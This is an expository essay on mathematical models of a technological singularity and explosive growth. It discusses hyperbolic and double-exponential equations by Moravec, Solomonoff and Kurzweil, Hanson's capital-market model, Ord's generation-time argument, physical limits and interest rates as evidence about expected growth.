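For a long time this growth is almost indistinguishable from Moore's law. Ten ordinary doubling times before the singularity, computers contribute 0.1% as much to knowledge as people do. Three doubling times before it, they contribute 14% as much, and computer speed grows 14% faster than it would with people alone. Computers contribute as much as people only one doubling time before the singularity, which would be two years if computing power normally doubled every two years.

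*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* presents a more recent model, which replaces the gradual handover with a sudden one. AI improves exponentially until it matches human engineers, then takes over its own design and improves hyperbolically. The paper's illustrative example measures ability by processor speed, assumes that speed doubles every 18 months, and starts people a hundredfold ahead. Under these assumptions, machines catch up in about ten years and their ability becomes infinite 2.2 years later. A tenfold error in the human lead moves the date by only five years, but the forecast is less robust than that suggests because it treats processor speed as a measure of research ability. If that is wrong, a more accurate estimate of the human lead will not help.

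Moravec called V = e^W, in which computer speed V rises exponentially with knowledge W, "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or reduces its effect, and searching a larger store of knowledge may take more computation. He therefore tried weaker assumptions and found that the singularity was hard to remove. If computers do all the research, starting from W = 0, knowledge becomes infinite after 1 unit of time under V = e^W, 2 units under V = e^√W and 24 units if the exponent is the fourth root of W. If speed rises only in proportion to knowledge (V = W), growth is exponential.

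One of Moravec's milder versions was V = W², where V is total computing power and W is knowledge. He supposed that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. Adding the steady contribution of people gives W′ = 1 + W², so W = tan(t), which reaches infinity at t = π/2. Moravec had expected assumptions this mild to produce tame growth.

### A complaint from growth economics

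The V = W² model came up in November 1999 on the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed future technology. The programmer Hal Finney had recently posted similar equations. In *Re: Hans Moravec*, Finney (1999) doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power. He expected diminishing returns, as well as losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Another member, Bill Brown, replied that diminishing returns were not close, because engineers had many ways to make computers faster.

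Robin Hanson, by then an assistant professor of economics at George Mason University, thought both were overlooking a more serious problem. In *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hanson (1999) objected that such exercises "try to reinvent fifty years of economic research". He argued that anyone can write down equations with or without singularities, and that forecasters should start from the equations that best explain growth in the present and over past millennia, then ask how computers would change them.

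Hanson described the usual approach with the formula

Y′ = F₁^a₁ · F₂^a₂ · F₃^a₃ · …

Y is output, each F is the amount of one input (such as physical capital, technology or skill), and each exponent a is below 1. Raising any single input alone therefore brings diminishing returns. Raising all of them together still brings increasing returns if the exponents add up to more than 1.

Suppose two inputs both grow in proportion to output. With exponents of 0.6 each, Y′ is proportional to Y^1.2, which is the power law with B = 0.2 and has a singularity. With exponents of 0.4 each, Y′ is proportional to Y^0.8, and growth is slower than exponential. Both cases have diminishing returns to each input, so Finney's objection does not rule out a singularity. Moravec's equation does not establish one either, because his V = W² amounts to giving two inputs an exponent of 1 each, more than Hanson's formula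 allows. Whether there is a singularity depends on the sum of the exponents for the inputs that can grow with output, since an input in fixed supply adds nothing to the feedback.

The economics that Hanson recommended was not neutral on explosive growth. Sandberg observes that published growth models usually seem to avoid it through the choice of equation. He cites Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who considered the rule X′ = g·X^φ for knowledge X and required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time or start from zero at a finite date in the past. Only φ = 1, ordinary exponential growth, meets both conditions. A model selected in this way cannot be evidence that growth will stay exponential. Not all growth economists excluded singularities, since Kremer had published a model with one six years before the exchange.

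Hanson's demand for evidence is still reasonable. Solomonoff and Moravec could have compared the returns to research they assumed with the record of computer research, but neither did. Their models show what would follow from those returns without establishing what the actual returns are.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

In a later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) looked for the exact point at which the singularity disappears and found the same narrow range between exponential growth and a singularity that Ord later described. The equation x′ = x·(1 + log x) falls within this range and gives the double exponential x = exp(e^t − 1). Multiplying in logarithms of logarithms made growth even faster without producing a singularity, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 restored it.

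Ray Kurzweil chose the double exponential. He set out his reasons in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Like Moravec, he used V for the power of computation and W for knowledge, but he made one proportional to the other:

V = c₁·W and W′ = c₂·V.

Substituting the first into the second gives W′ = c₁c₂·W, so knowledge grows exponentially. Kurzweil then added the resources that society devotes to computing, N, and assumed that they grow exponentially too: N = c₃·e^(c₄t). If progress depends on both resources and computing power, W′ = c₂·N·V, which becomes

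W′ = c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t)·W.

The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t), which itself grows exponentially. Adding it up over time gives

W = W₀·exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·(e^(c₄t) − 1)],

where W₀ is the starting value. Kurzweil's printed formula leaves out the −1, which changes W only by a constant factor.

The result depends on resources growing at a fixed rate regardless of knowledge, and Sandberg saw no clear reason for this. If knowledge makes society richer, N should rise with W. Even if N is proportional only to W^0.1, W′ is proportional to W^1.1 and the singularity returns. Kurzweil himself wrote that the exponential growth of technology makes the economy grow exponentially, which supports a link between knowledge and resources.

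He also gave a second derivation, based on networks. A network with n users serves n people. If it doubles in size, each user gains something, but less than twice as much, and Kurzweil thought the value to each user rose with log(n). The total value is then proportional to n·log(n). He considered the n² proposed by Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, an overstatement. Applying the same pattern to knowledge gives

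W′ = W + W·ln W.

Starting from W = 1, the solution is W = exp(e^t − 1), the same curve Moravec had found.

The network argument supports diminishing benefits to each user more strongly than it supports this equation. The internet's usefulness to its users is different from the speed at which existing knowledge produces new knowledge, and Kurzweil gave no independent reason why both should follow the same formula. He acknowledged that making V proportional to W was conservative, because innovations often multiply one another's effects. He showed that knowledge would reach infinity if it grew at the rate C^W, with C above 1, or even W².

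He rejected those equations partly because they led to infinite knowledge, which he found hard to imagine when matter and energy appear to be finite. But finite resources would also eventually stop a double exponential or an ordinary exponential, so they are not a reason to favour n·log(n) over a power law before that point.

Kurzweil's other reason was that past trends matched a double exponential. He reported that computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. These rounded figures fit a hyperbola at least as well. On a double exponential path, the doubling time falls by the same ratio in equal periods, so if it fell from three years to one, it would be about 1.7 years halfway through the period. On a hyperbolic path, it falls by the same amount in equal periods, so it would be two years at that point,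 a difference too small to detect in data this rough. The hyperbolic doubling time would reach zero around the middle of the twenty-first century, when computing power would become infinite.

To forecast actual dates, he fitted a double exponential to the price of computing. He took the human brain as equivalent to 10^16 calculations per second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023 and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049. By then the doubling time on his curve is about eight months, and it keeps shortening without ever reaching zero.

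Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, suggested that the singularity might fail if the effectiveness of software rose only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware, H. But if software still takes over hardware research, and the growth rate of hardware is proportional to software's effectiveness, then H′ is proportional to H·log(H). This is almost the same equation as before, and it makes hardware grow double exponentially. The failure Vinge had in mind requires software to be too weak to do the research at all, which was one of the symptoms he listed.

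### Who really predicts infinity

None of these writers forecast that anything physical would become infinite. Several used equations that do.

| Author | What the equation implies | View of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Good | No growth equation | Predicted an explosion, with no date for infinity |
| Vinge | No growth equation | Said in 2005 that nothing need become infinite |
| Solomonoff | Infinity in about 4.5 to 21 years | Took it as a sign that the equations had broken down |
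| Moravec | Infinity in most versions | Implied by the mathematics; he did not say that it would happen |
| Kurzweil | Finite at every date | Doubted that infinite knowledge was possible |

In the 2020 self-improvement model, the "strong" singularity is the date at which AI becomes infinite, though the paper acknowledges that AI cannot reach infinity in practice. Sandberg's survey names the physicist Frank Tipler as a possible exception to the general disbelief in real infinities. Tipler proposed that a collapsing universe would hold infinite information at its final moment, but even in that case, those inside would experience endless time before that moment arrived.

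Vinge's 2005 talk also distinguished a hard takeoff, perhaps lasting less than 100 hours, from a soft takeoff, which would take years and have a beginning and end that people might dispute. He cited books by Kurzweil and Moravec as examples of soft takeoffs. The event they had in mind is therefore more gradual than a vertical line on a graph of their equations suggests.

In Solomonoff's model with R = 0.1, the research community doubles after 5.3 years, is ten times its original size after 9.8 and a hundred times after 10.9, and becomes infinite about six weeks later. Even if some limit stopped growth at a hundredfold, the great change he predicted would therefore arrive on almost the same date. An obstacle could delay it by decades only by slowing research while the community was still close to its original size.

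## The objection that infinite growth is impossible

The hyperbolic models of Kremer, Solomonoff and Moravec all reach infinity at a definite date, and nobody expects a real economy or computer to do the same. The simplest objection to these models therefore needs no economics:

1. The model implies infinite output at a finite date.
2. Infinite output is impossible.
3. Therefore the model is false.

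If both premises hold, the model cannot be true at every date. But it could still be accurate for decades before it fails, and most forecasters care about those decades. The argument also does not apply to some fast-growth forecasts, such as Kurzweil's double exponential, which never reaches infinity and so makes the first premise false.

### Solow's Christmas remark and the choice of equations

The best-known version of the objection comes from the economist Robert Solow, who wrote in 1994 that it is one thing to say that a quantity will eventually pass any limit, and quite another to say "that it will exceed any stated bound before Christmas." Tom Davidson quotes the passage in his report for Open Philanthropy.

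In *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge*, Hakenes and Irmen based a test for growth equations on Solow's point. To pass, an equation must not make knowledge infinite at a future date or zero at a past one, and knowledge must shrink towards zero further back in time. Among equations of the form X′ = g·X^φ, where X is knowledge, only exponential growth (φ = 1) passes.

The test is extremely strict. Suppose knowledge is growing at 2% a year today. If φ is 1.01, knowledge becomes infinite in 5,000 years, and if φ is 0.99, it was zero 5,000 years ago. No data could distinguish either value from 1. A review of *On the long-run evolution of technological knowledge* therefore describes a plausible path as a "probability-zero event". Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, concluded more broadly that even if economists replace exponential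 growth with a more general idea of steady growth, their models still need some condition to hold exactly.

Models that many critics of explosive growth prefer also fail the test. If ideas get harder to find, φ is below 1, so with a constant number of researchers knowledge must have started from zero at some past date. If the number of researchers grows exponentially and the initial level of knowledge is high enough, there is no such date. But unless that initial level is exactly right, knowledge levels off above zero as one looks further back, which also fails the test.

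Economists use such models anyway. They usually take the initial level of knowledge as given by history. Hakenes and Irmen point out that this assumes some other equation applied earlier. If an equation need not hold for all of the past, it is hard to see why it must hold for all of the future.

### A model can fit for a long time and then fail

Sandberg replies that there is no reason to require a highly simplified growth model to hold forever. He compares the model's singularity to those in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which mark where the theories stop applying. In his view, a growth model's plausibility depends mainly on how well it fits the past and present.

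The doomsday formula for population also fails in the distant past. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) mentions that the formula gives a world population of one person nearly 200 billion years ago. The universe is far younger than that. This failure does not affect whether the formula described the two thousand years to which von Foerster's group fitted it. Ordinary exponential growth has the same problem. At 3% a year, world output would be 10^100 times its present size in about 7,800 years, but output could still have grown exponentially in the twentieth century.

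Davidson says the infinity could mean either that the model never describes growth correctly or that it does so only up to some point. He prefers the second interpretation, partly because many good theories work only within limits. Newton's mechanics, for example, is accurate for objects moving much slower than light. He also argues that growth would stop accelerating because the feedback from output to capital and technology, and back to output, weakens once people are making the best possible use of a fixed stock of resources. This explains why output never becomes infinite, but it doesn't imply that the economy is already near the limit.

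How much of a forecast remains valid depends on when the model fails. The table uses the earlier hyperbola, which reaches infinity after about 61 years with B = 0.55 and a starting growth rate of 3%.

| Years before infinity when the model fails | Growth rate by then | Output compared with the start | Output after the same time at a steady 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.5% | 2.1 times | 1.9 times |
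| 20 | 9% | 7.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 6 | 30% | 67 times | 5.1 times |
| 1 | about 180% | about 1,700 times | 6.0 times |

Solow's objection rules out infinite growth, including any forecast of it on a given date, but not a large, finite acceleration. A model still predicts explosive growth if it fails six years before that date, but almost nothing unusual if it fails forty years before.

However, the reply does not show that such an acceleration will occur. World population stopped following the hyperbolic curve about fifty years before the date when the curve reaches infinity, and growth had peaked at little more than 2% a year. According to *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, the statistical error is also so large that reliably estimating that date is almost impossible. Forecasters therefore need separate evidence that the limits are still far away.

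The second premise can also fail, depending on what the model measures. Ord gives the example of a machine's average time between failures, measured here in tasks. If the machine fails on one task in a hundred, the average is about a hundred, and if it never fails, the average is infinite. That infinity only means the machine is perfectly reliable on those tasks, which need not require unlimited intelligence. World output can't be infinite in a similarly harmless way, so the second premise holds for it.

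### Why infinity requires ever-shorter rounds

Ord's more important argument is that growth to infinity is unlikely even if nothing runs out. An equation such as A′ = A² assumes that each improvement immediately starts producing more improvements. In practice, someone has to design, build and test a better machine before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

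If ability A starts at 1 and time is in years, A′ = A² gives infinite ability after one year. If improvements instead arrive in yearly rounds, each adding A² to A, ability is only 2 after one year. It grows extremely fast but stays finite, because only a finite number of rounds happen before any date and each adds a finite amount. Ability would also stay finite under any other formula for the gain per round.

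Now suppose each round adds only 1 to ability, but the first takes a year and every later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds fit into two years, so ability passes every finite level before then.

| Rounds completed | Yearly rounds: years elapsed | Yearly rounds: ability | Halving rounds: years elapsed | Halving rounds: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
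| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 42 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,806 | 1.88 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.3 million | 1.94 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 11 trillion | 1.97 | 7 |
| No limit | never ends | finite at every date | 2 | infinite |

A growth curve becomes vertical only if its slope, the gain divided by the time taken, rises without limit before some date. In a loop with finite gains, the time per round must therefore approach zero. Ord proves that ability becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when all the rounds together take a finite time and ability has no ceiling. Larger gains per round cannot compensate for rounds that shrink too slowly. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the length of a round approaches zero, but the first thousand rounds take 7.5 years, the first million take 14.4, and the total grows without limit. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many rounds fit into about a century.

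Doubling times can therefore be misleading. In the sixth year of the yearly loop, ability doubles every 17 days on average, and the doubling time keeps falling towards zero. The loop never reaches a singularity, because each round still takes a year, but a forecaster who saw only the doubling times might expect one.

The theorem does not show which loop would matter more in practice. The yearly loop multiplies ability by eleven trillion in six years without reaching infinity. The halving loop does reach infinity, but its ability is only 26 when its rounds first take less than a second. If rounds could not get shorter than about a second, ability would rise linearly from then on, by roughly one unit a second.

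### Which rounds have a minimum length

Some ways of improving AI take much longer than others. Ord estimates that it takes decades to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on today's chips. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, takes months. Redesigning a scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and organises its work, can take seconds.

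The fastest loop cannot replace the others. A model could rewrite its scaffold thousands of times a day, but the gains would probably run out if the model itself stayed the same. Training could also become faster. Ord discusses a proposal by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which each AI system makes the next one slightly quicker to train, but he expects training time to reach a minimum.

The minimum time needed to build a chip plant or run an experiment is more obvious. However quickly an AI can design the plant, workers or robots must still move materials and install equipment. A study of how a material ages over five years takes five years unless researchers find a valid way to speed up the ageing. Davidson lists physical experiments, the transport of materials and the time people need to adjust among the possible obstacles to explosive growth. He thinks it less than 50% likely that any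 such obstacle would prevent growth of 30% a year, although he calls the arguments speculative.

Any minimum generation time above zero rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but its length strongly affects how fast growth can be. If each generation doubles ability, a ten-year minimum limits growth to about 7% a year, while a one-month minimum allows growth of about 4,000-fold a year. Ord lacks the measurements needed to judge which is closer to the truth for AI research as a whole, and suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

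He thinks growth might go through several stages. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then slows as ability nears its ceiling. Only the second stage is faster than exponential, and a hyperbola could fit it well for a time. The change could be dangerous even without this acceleration. If AI simply made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year, and society would have much less time to respond.

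### Physical limits on size and speed

Physics also limits the final size of any economy. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume that a civilisation can reach in time t is at most (4/3)π(ct)³, where c is the speed of light. Sandberg uses this formula to show that an economy that needs a fixed amount of space per unit of output cannot grow exponentially forever. The reachable volume grows at a rate of 3/t, which is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years.

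Energy would become a problem sooner. The Sun emits about 20 trillion times as much power as people now use. If energy use rose in step with output, growth of 3% a year would require all of that power in about a thousand years. An economy confined to the sunlight that reaches the Earth would reach its limit in about three hundred years. On the hyperbola with B = 0.55, output would reach the Earth's limit about five months before it became infinite, and the Sun's limit about a minute and a half before.

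Knowledge can become more valuable without using proportionally more energy or space, so its limits are less clear. Sandberg cites the Bekenstein bound, which limits the information that a system of a given size and energy can hold. The bound is about 10^43 bits for a system of one kilogram and one metre. A large hard drive of roughly that weight holds around 10^14 bits, so storage could increase enormously but not infinitely. Sandberg also considers that there may be only finitely many useful facts about nature, in which case knowledge would eventually level off.

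Limits below those set by physics may matter more, though no one knows where they lie. Ord notes that even a perfect silicon chip might fall far short of what physics allows, and that neural networks might do worse than some other AI design using the same computing power. A lack of training data could stop progress even earlier.

A ceiling on technology would not necessarily stop fast growth either. Davidson considers an economy in which machines do all the work and technology has reached its maximum level, A_max. Output is then A_max·K, where K is the stock of machines. If the economy reinvests a share s of output, and a share δ of the machines wears out each year, growth is s·A_max − δ. With A_max = 2, reinvestment of 20% and wear of 10%, growth is 30% a year. This growth is exponential and would continue until materials, energy or finance ran short.

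### Modis and the claim that every exponential is an S-curve

The physicist Theodore Modis (2012) argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that the limit to growth is close. He claimed that all natural growth follows an S-curve, usually a logistic, and that what looks exponential is only the early part of the curve.

Modis tried to estimate lower and upper limits on how much growth remains. An exponential curve is 15% above the matching logistic when the logistic has reached 13% of its ceiling, so if the two are still hard to tell apart, the ceiling must be at least about seven times the present level. For the upper limit, Modis assumed that a process cannot seriously affect society before it reaches roughly a tenth of its final size. In his examples, growth began to matter at 7% to 13% of the ceiling, so he expected at most a fourteenfold increase after that point.

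The objection's weak point is its reliance on an upper limit, because a technology can change society long before it reaches a tenth of its eventual size. Computers were already important in 1989, when Intel's 486 processor had about 1.2 million transistors. The Intel chip that Modis expected in 2012 had about 3 billion, some 2,600 times as many.

Nor can early data reveal the ceiling. The logistic curve is

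X = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and a is the early growth rate. Well before the midpoint, this is almost exactly M·e^(−a·t₀)·e^(at). The data then depend on M and t₀ only through the product M·e^(−a·t₀), so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint gives the same curve. At 3% growth, a ceiling ten times as high moves the midpoint 77 years later, and nobody could see the difference in advance. Modis's own fits show the problem. His S-curve for world population in the twentieth century is already flattening, while the one for the period since year 0 rises towards 1.75 trillion people by the year 2700. Modis gave the second ceiling an uncertainty of up to 75% either way.

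Some of his forecasts have done well. He fitted a curve to American deaths from AIDS up to 1988, which showed them levelling off at 2.3% of all deaths in the 1990s. Others feared continued exponential growth, but later figures matched his curve well. Several of his other forecasts did badly. He put the ceiling for internet use at 72% of Americans, not much above 67% of people in the European Union, and 33% in the rest of the world within ten years, though he allowed for a later wave of growth. By 2024 more than 90% of Americans and about two-thirds of the world's population were online. He also expected growth in American output to slow progressively from 2013, but it averaged about 2.4% a year from 2012 to 2023, up from about 1.8% between 2000 and 2012. His S-curve for American oil implied falling annual production, but in 2018 production passed its 1970 peak after companies learned to extract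 oil from shale.

Modis and Kurzweil disagreed for years about which curve fitted a list of major events in the history of life and technology. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) continues this work by fitting a logistic curve to the complexity of 27 such milestones. The curve's midpoint is around 1990, at the 28th and latest milestone. Similarly, in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fit the sum of several logistic curves to the number of well-known AI systems developed up to 2023. They find that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and expect it to fade around 2035–2040 without a fundamental innovation.

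In both cases, and in Modis's forecast for American output, the midpoint falls close to the end of the data. A logistic fitted to a series that is still rising can easily put the midpoint there by mistake, though growth may have been about to slow each time. The AI forecast is also weak because it counts systems rather than measuring what they can do, and because a fundamental innovation would start another curve.

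Kurzweil had already accepted that individual technologies follow S-curves. He expected a new technology to take over whenever an old one slowed, as integrated circuits did from separate transistors. Modis replied that the successive S-curves together form a larger one, with its own ceiling. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Kurzweil maintained that they disagreed only about how long the curves would take to level off.

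Even if Modis is right that all growth ends, an S-curve need not begin as an exponential. The percentage growth rate of a single logistic falls from the start, so it cannot explain why world output grew faster in the twentieth century than in the Middle Ages. A series of logistics can explain this if each new one grows faster than the last, and so can a modified hyperbola, such as A′ = s·A²·(1 − A/M), where M is again the ceiling. If A starts at a thousandth of its ceiling, its growth rate rises about 250-fold, peaks when A reaches half the ceiling, and then falls.

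## Saving, investment and the supply of capital

Physical limits may be far away, but growth requires people to give up some consumption from the start. A new machine, laboratory or training course uses labour and materials that could have provided something to consume today. People want a return for consuming later rather than now. In his 1998 paper, Hanson worked out how high that return would have to be for growth to become explosive.

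### Hanson's market for capital

Hanson treated investment as a market in which savers supply capital and investment projects create the demand for it. He defined capital broadly as anything that helps to make products, including skills. If investors fund the best projects first, the market return equals the return on the worst project they fund.

Savers want compensation for waiting. They also want compensation for lending at a time when they are poorer than they expect to be later, since extra income will matter less to them then. Hanson's supply equation is

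r = p + g,

where r is the market return, p is impatience and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. (A more general version multiplies g by a measure of people's aversion to risk, which he put at about 1.) He set p at 3% a year, so a benefit loses half its value in 23 years. He thought evolution would favour roughly this degree of impatience, because a child arrives a generation later and shares half of a parent's genes.

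Investors do not receive everything their projects produce, since other people can copy an invention without paying for it. If the total return is A and investors keep a fraction i of it, then r = i·A. Total growth, including population growth n, is the share of output saved, s, multiplied by the total return, so g + n = s·A. Together, the three equations give

r = (p − n)/(1 − s/i).

The market return therefore depends on s/i, the saving share divided by the fraction of returns that investors keep. The table uses Hanson's values of 3% for impatience and 1.4% for population growth.

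| s/i | Market return | Growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 68% (Hanson's estimate for 1995) | 5% | 2% |
| 80% | 8% | 5% |
| 90% | 16% | 13% |
| 95% | 32% | 29% |
| 99% | 160% | 157% |

Hanson saw two modes of growth in this curve. In the slow mode, at the top of the table, human impatience keeps the return at a few per cent. Better technology makes more projects worth funding, so people save more, but the return hardly changes. In the fast mode, people already save almost as much as they ever would, and the world's total wealth limits investment. Better technology then raises the return, and growth can become very fast.

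Hanson argued that a few spectacular inventions could not speed up growth in the slow mode because nobody owns the right to a project far in advance. Investors who expect a new kind of car or software to be lucrative will race to be first, starting as soon as they can expect an ordinary return. This race eliminates the extra profit they could have made by waiting. To raise the market return, a technology must improve the worst project that anyone funds, which means improving almost every kind of investment. Hanson doubted that any single technology could do this quickly, partly because inputs that did not improve would hold back the rest.

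### What it would take to switch modes

Hanson used "singularity" to mean growth per person far above p, and he gave three conditions for it. Investment must benefit other people on balance, so that i is below 1. Saving must be close to i. The worst project that gets funded must still earn far more than p. The curve has this shape only if population also grows more slowly than p, and world population growth has fallen further below that limit since 1998.

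In Hanson's model, high returns are enough to bring about the saving that explosive growth requires. If investors keep half of the total return, as Hanson assumed for his estimates, then for consumption per person to grow at 30% a year, the market return must be 33% and the total return 66%, compared with 10% in 1995. The saving share would only have to rise from 34% to 48%. In the model, then, a shortage of good projects is the main obstacle to explosive growth, since even impatient people would save enough to pay for machines that offered such returns.

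Hanson estimated that s/i rose from 13% in 1750 to 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. If the trend continued, s/i would reach nearly 100% around 2150, his rough date for a possible singularity.

However, Hanson calculated these percentages from past growth rates, not from records of what people saved, using the relation s/i = (g + n)/(p + g), which his equations imply. His date is therefore another extrapolation from the historical acceleration of growth. It also assumes a particular curve. If s/i rises in a straight line to 100%, the growth rate is about 8 divided by the number of years left until then, which is a hyperbola with B of about 0.13. Growth would pass 30% a year about 25 years before s/i reached 100%.

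Between 2000 and 2019 world output grew by roughly 3.7% a year and population by about 1.2%, which gives an s/i of about 68%, the same as in 1995. If the trend had continued in a straight line, s/i would have reached 71%, but the gap is too small to refute the forecast.

### An economy in which capital does all the work

If self-reproducing machines offered high returns, capital and output would grow at the rate s·a − d, as in Davidson's example of an economy run by machines. Here s is the share of output saved, a is the output that each unit of capital produces in a year, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year.

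This rate stays constant only if a does. In an economy that needs workers, a falls as capital accumulates. Under a common textbook assumption, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only 26%, so output per machine falls by 37%. Extra saving therefore speeds up growth only temporarily. If machines can do everything workers do, adding machines no longer creates a shortage of workers, and a need not fall.

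The first row of the table uses Hanson's figures for 1995, which count skills as capital. He worked out the saving share from actual growth, so the figures necessarily reproduce that growth. The second row counts only physical capital, on the rough assumption that it is worth three years of output. The other rows are illustrations.

| Economy | Output per unit of capital, a | Share saved, s | Wear, d | Growth per year | Doubling time |
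|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995, including skills | 0.15 | 56% | 5% | 3.4% | 20 years |
| Today, physical capital only | 0.33 | 25% | 5% | 3.3% | 21 years |
| The same with twice the saving | 0.33 | 50% | 5% | 12% | 6 years |
| A machine can build its equal in a year | 1 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 21 months |
| A machine can build its equal in a month | 12 | 50% | 10% | 590% | 6 weeks |

The second row shows the effect of replacing labour alone. If today's machines could run without workers but were no more productive, capital could keep growing at 3.3% a year without further inventions. Explosive growth also requires machines that quickly produce enough to cover their cost.

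Every row describes exponential growth. A rising saving rate can make growth hyper-exponential only temporarily, because the growth rate cannot exceed a, even with s at 100% and d at zero. As in the machine version of Kremer's model, replacing labour with machines makes growth hyper-exponential only if the machines also keep improving.

People would probably be willing to save enough for explosive growth. If a machine can build another like itself in a year and 10% of machines wear out each year, the owner's return is 90% a year. Under Hanson's supply equation, if investors keep the whole return, people would save 97% of output and consumption would grow at 87% a year. If the value of extra income fell twice as fast as he assumed, they would save 54% and growth would be about 44% a year, which still counts as explosive.

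### Whether borrowing limits keep growth exponential

A company can invest more than it saves by borrowing, but lenders set limits. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, claim that under such limits the capital behind AI can grow at most exponentially in the long run. They assume that each year's borrowing cannot exceed a fixed multiple λ of existing capital, and that every unit borrowed costs at least κ. Capital then satisfies

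K′ ≤ s·Π(K) − d·K + λ(1 − κ)·K,

where Π(K) is the highest profit that capital K can earn and s is the share of profit reinvested.

They also assume diminishing returns, because each extra unit of computing power or energy adds less output and large orders push up the price of equipment. Profit therefore stays below some linear function of capital, K, and so does the whole right-hand side of the equation. Suppose profit is at most 20% of capital and firms reinvest all of it, lenders add up to 30% of capital at a cost of 5% of the loan, and wear is 10% of capital. Capital can then grow by at most about 38.5% a year. Such a limit rules out a singularity in capital but still allows explosive growth.

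The argument, which the preprint only sketches, has a gap. It treats the highest possible profit as a function of capital alone, although output elsewhere in the model also rises with the AI's capability. Suppose profit is proportional to I·K^0.8, where I is capability and K is capital. At a fixed capability, capital has diminishing returns, as the proof requires. But if capability rises in proportion to capital, profit is proportional to K^1.8, and reinvested profit alone makes capital infinite at a finite date. The bound holds if technology does not improve, or improves too little to offset diminishing returns, but those who forecast a singularity expect much faster improvement.

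The result also does not limit capability directly. Under the same theorem, capability can become infinite while capital grows only exponentially, if the feedback from capability to further improvement is strong enough and no physical limit prevents it. Borrowing limits may well slow an AI boom, but the preprint does not show that they would make its growth exponential.

### Interest rates as a test of growth forecasts

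If savers want higher returns when they expect to be richer, interest rates should show whether investors expect explosive growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, based a test on this idea. They used the Ramsey rule, a standard formula of which Hanson's supply equation is a version:

r = ρ + g/σ.

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year implies a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

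An expected catastrophe would also raise interest rates, because people have little reason to save for a future they do not expect to see. Low rates would therefore suggest that investors expected neither faster growth nor catastrophe, but high rates would not show which they expected. Share prices are harder to interpret because faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them.

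In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the economy within that time, or the market was badly wrong.

The test works only if expected growth affects interest rates. Chow and his colleagues compared ten-year real rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. Using inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, they found that an extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample, where they calculated real rates by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields, the increase was only 0.2 points. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates also tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

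Expected growth was only loosely linked to interest rates, accounting for roughly a quarter of the variation in the inflation-linked sample and about 1% in the larger one. Although the 2023 paper says that higher growth expectations cause higher rates, its section on causal evidence was still marked as in progress. Several earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship, but many of them used short-term rates, which central banks strongly influence. The data cover ordinary changes in growth, and nobody has observed how interest rates respond when investors expect 30% growth.

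On 19 November 2026 the US government sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.903%, which *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports as the highest at such an auction since July 2002. Four days later the thirty-year real yield was 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), and the ten-year yield was about a percentage point higher than a year before. The ten-year yield reached its record of 4.41% in January 2000, yet American output grew by only about 1.8% a year from then until 2012.

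These yields are much too low for investors to be confident of explosive growth, but they are compatible with a substantial chance of it. Suppose everyone knows that consumption will grow by 1% a year for twenty years and then by 30% a year for ten. With the values above, the Ramsey rule gives a thirty-year real rate of 11.7%. If the boom has a 10% chance and growth otherwise stays at 1%, the rate is 2.3%, compared with 2% if there is no chance of a boom. A 50% chance gives 4.1%. A possible boom raises the rate so little because savers care most about the outcomes in which they will need the money, which are the ones without a boom.

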